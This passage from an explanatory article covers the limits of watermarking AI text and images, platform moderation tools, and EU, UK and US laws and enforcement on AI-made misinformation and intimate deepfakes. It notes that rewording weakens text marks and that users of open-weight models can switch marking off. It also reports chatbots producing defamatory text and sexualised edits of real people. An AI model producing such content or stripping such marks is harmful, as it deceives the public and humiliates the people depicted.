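Text is harder to mark because it has no pixels in which to hide a pattern. One method uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into two halves and makes the model slightly favour one. Suppose that ordinary text takes 50% of its tokens from the favoured half and marked text takes 60%. A marked article of 200 tokens would contain about 120 favoured tokens, and ordinary text of that length contains at least that many only about 0.3% of the time. A marked post of 30 tokens would contain about 18, which ordinary text reaches about 18% of the time. The mark is therefore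 fairly reliable for an article but almost useless for a short comment, and rewording or translating the text weakens it further.

Even a perfect mark shows only which tool made an image or video, not whether it is deceptive. A birthday card and a forged news report can have the same mark, and a genuine photograph with a false caption has no mark. Viewers may also ignore the mark, as many seem to have done with Sora's fake arrest videos. Nor does a mark help a woman whose colleagues are passing round a sexualised picture of her.

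Marks on AI-generated pictures help investigators trace a picture to the product that made it. But people who get used to seeing labels on fakes may trust unlabeled pictures more. Open-weight models will keep producing unmarked pictures, since anyone who runs the model can usually switch the marking off.

### Moderation where people post

Platforms can see who posted a message, how fast, and which other accounts shared it, though not the request that produced it. They can also respond to the person it attacks. These abilities matter most when the text looks ordinary but the accounts are deceptive. The operators of the campaign against Takaichi reported that platforms quickly removed many of their accounts.

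Limiting hateful text depends more on detectors, which often wrongly flag harmless posts about minorities and miss hostility expressed without slurs. One newer approach is to give a model the platform's written rules and ask whether a post breaks them. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of open-weight models for this purpose, in 2025. A moderator can change the rules without training a new detector, which helps when a new insult appears, but the model can still misclassify posts that are ironic or depend on context.

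Platforms can check uploads for known intimate images by comparing them with a database of digital fingerprints. The StopNCII service lets victims create the fingerprint on their own devices, so they do not have to send the picture to anyone. Participating platforms can then block copies. A new fake made from the same photograph would probably have a different fingerprint, and the system cannot block copies shared in a private group chat on a service that does not take part.

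Users' protection also depends on what each platform forbids. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, and it loosened its rules on hateful conduct. Facebook may therefore allow text that a chatbot refuses to write. A chatbot may also freely mass-produce political comments, although posting them from fake accounts breaks platforms' rules.

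### Which laws cover text and which cover only images

Neither the European Union, the United Kingdom nor the United States has a general ban on writing something false with AI. Their laws deal with labelling, illegal content, the conduct of platforms, and intimate images:

| Rule | Text | Images and video | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, marking | Yes | Yes | AI providers |
| EU AI Act, disclosure | Some published text | Deepfakes | Professional users |
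| EU Digital Services Act | Yes | Yes | Platforms and search engines |
| UK Online Safety Act, duties on services | Yes | Yes | Platforms and search services |
| UK intimate-image offences | No | Yes | Individuals |
| US Take It Down Act | No | Yes | Individuals and platforms |
| California AI Transparency Act | No | Yes | Large AI providers |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. People who use AI in their work, but not private individuals, must also disclose deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The duty for text does not apply if someone has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper that accepted an article from the invented Dr Godsin would therefore not have to disclose that AI wrote it, as long as an editor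 had read it.

The article took effect on 2 August 2026. Amendments that EU negotiators agreed on in May gave systems already on the market until 2 December to add their marks. From that date, the amendments also ban AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without consent. A company that breaks the marking rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

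The Digital Services Act applies mainly to the services that carry the content. It requires platforms to let people report illegal posts and to act on those reports. EU law requires member states to criminalise incitement to hatred on grounds such as race and religion, but not sex. A 2024 directive on violence against women fills part of this gap by covering online incitement to hatred based on gender and the sharing of manipulated intimate images. Member states have until June 2027 to put it into national law.

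Most misinformation is legal, so the Digital Services Act does not order platforms to delete it. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must instead assess and reduce risks to elections, public health and the fight against gender-based violence. OpenAI reported about 120 million such users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, but these duties begin only after the European Commission formally designates a service.

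Britain's Online Safety Act also requires services to deal with illegal content, including incitement to racial or religious hatred. It created an offence of knowingly sending a false message intended to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm, which can cover text from a chatbot. The offence would not cover a false article whose writer only wants to win votes. The Act's duties apply to a chatbot if it searches several websites or lets users share content with each other. However, Ofcom, the regulator, said in early 2026 that it could not investigate how the standalone Grok app created images. The government promised to close this gap.

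In England and Wales, it is a crime to share an intimate deepfake and, since February 2026, to create one or ask someone else to create one. The law treats parts of the body covered only by underwear as exposed, so a court might have to decide whether a bikini counts as underwear.

In the United States, the First Amendment protects most hateful speech and many false statements, with exceptions such as threats, defamation and fraud. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one because it conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts and the other because it violated free speech. Defamation law can apply to a chatbot's text, but in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a suit brought by Mark Walters, a radio host. ChatGPT had falsely described Walters to a journalist as an accused embezzler, but the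 journalist had not believed it.

The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026 platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law covers nudity and sexual acts, so it would not cover most of the bikini pictures that people made with Gemini and ChatGPT, or a picture with the hijab removed. It covers an AI-made image only if it is indistinguishable from a real one, although an obvious fake can also humiliate someone. It punishes only publication, so a man who makes a picture of a colleague and keeps it to himself does not break this law.

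### What regulators have enforced

The European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data. None of these breaches concerned a particular false or hateful post, but the badges can make a fake account look credible, and researchers need the data to find campaigns.

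In November 2025, Ofcom fined the company behind a site that makes fake nude images £50,000 for failing to check users' ages, not for the images. British courts had already used the false-message offence against people who spread false stories during the riots of summer 2024, in cases that did not depend on whether AI had written the text.

American authorities have acted against AI-made audio and images. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission fined a political consultant $6 million over calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged people not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. The fine was for breaking a rule against falsified caller information, which would not have covered the same message in a social media post. In April 2026 an Ohio man pleaded guilty in what prosecutors described as the first conviction under the Take It Down Act.

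The sexualised images from Grok brought the fastest response. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026, and the Commission opened its own two weeks later. On 14 January X announced that it would stop Grok's account on the platform from editing pictures of real people into bikinis and other revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok by then, so Ofcom's investigation was not the only pressure on X. But X made the change within days, long before any investigation could have ended in a fine.
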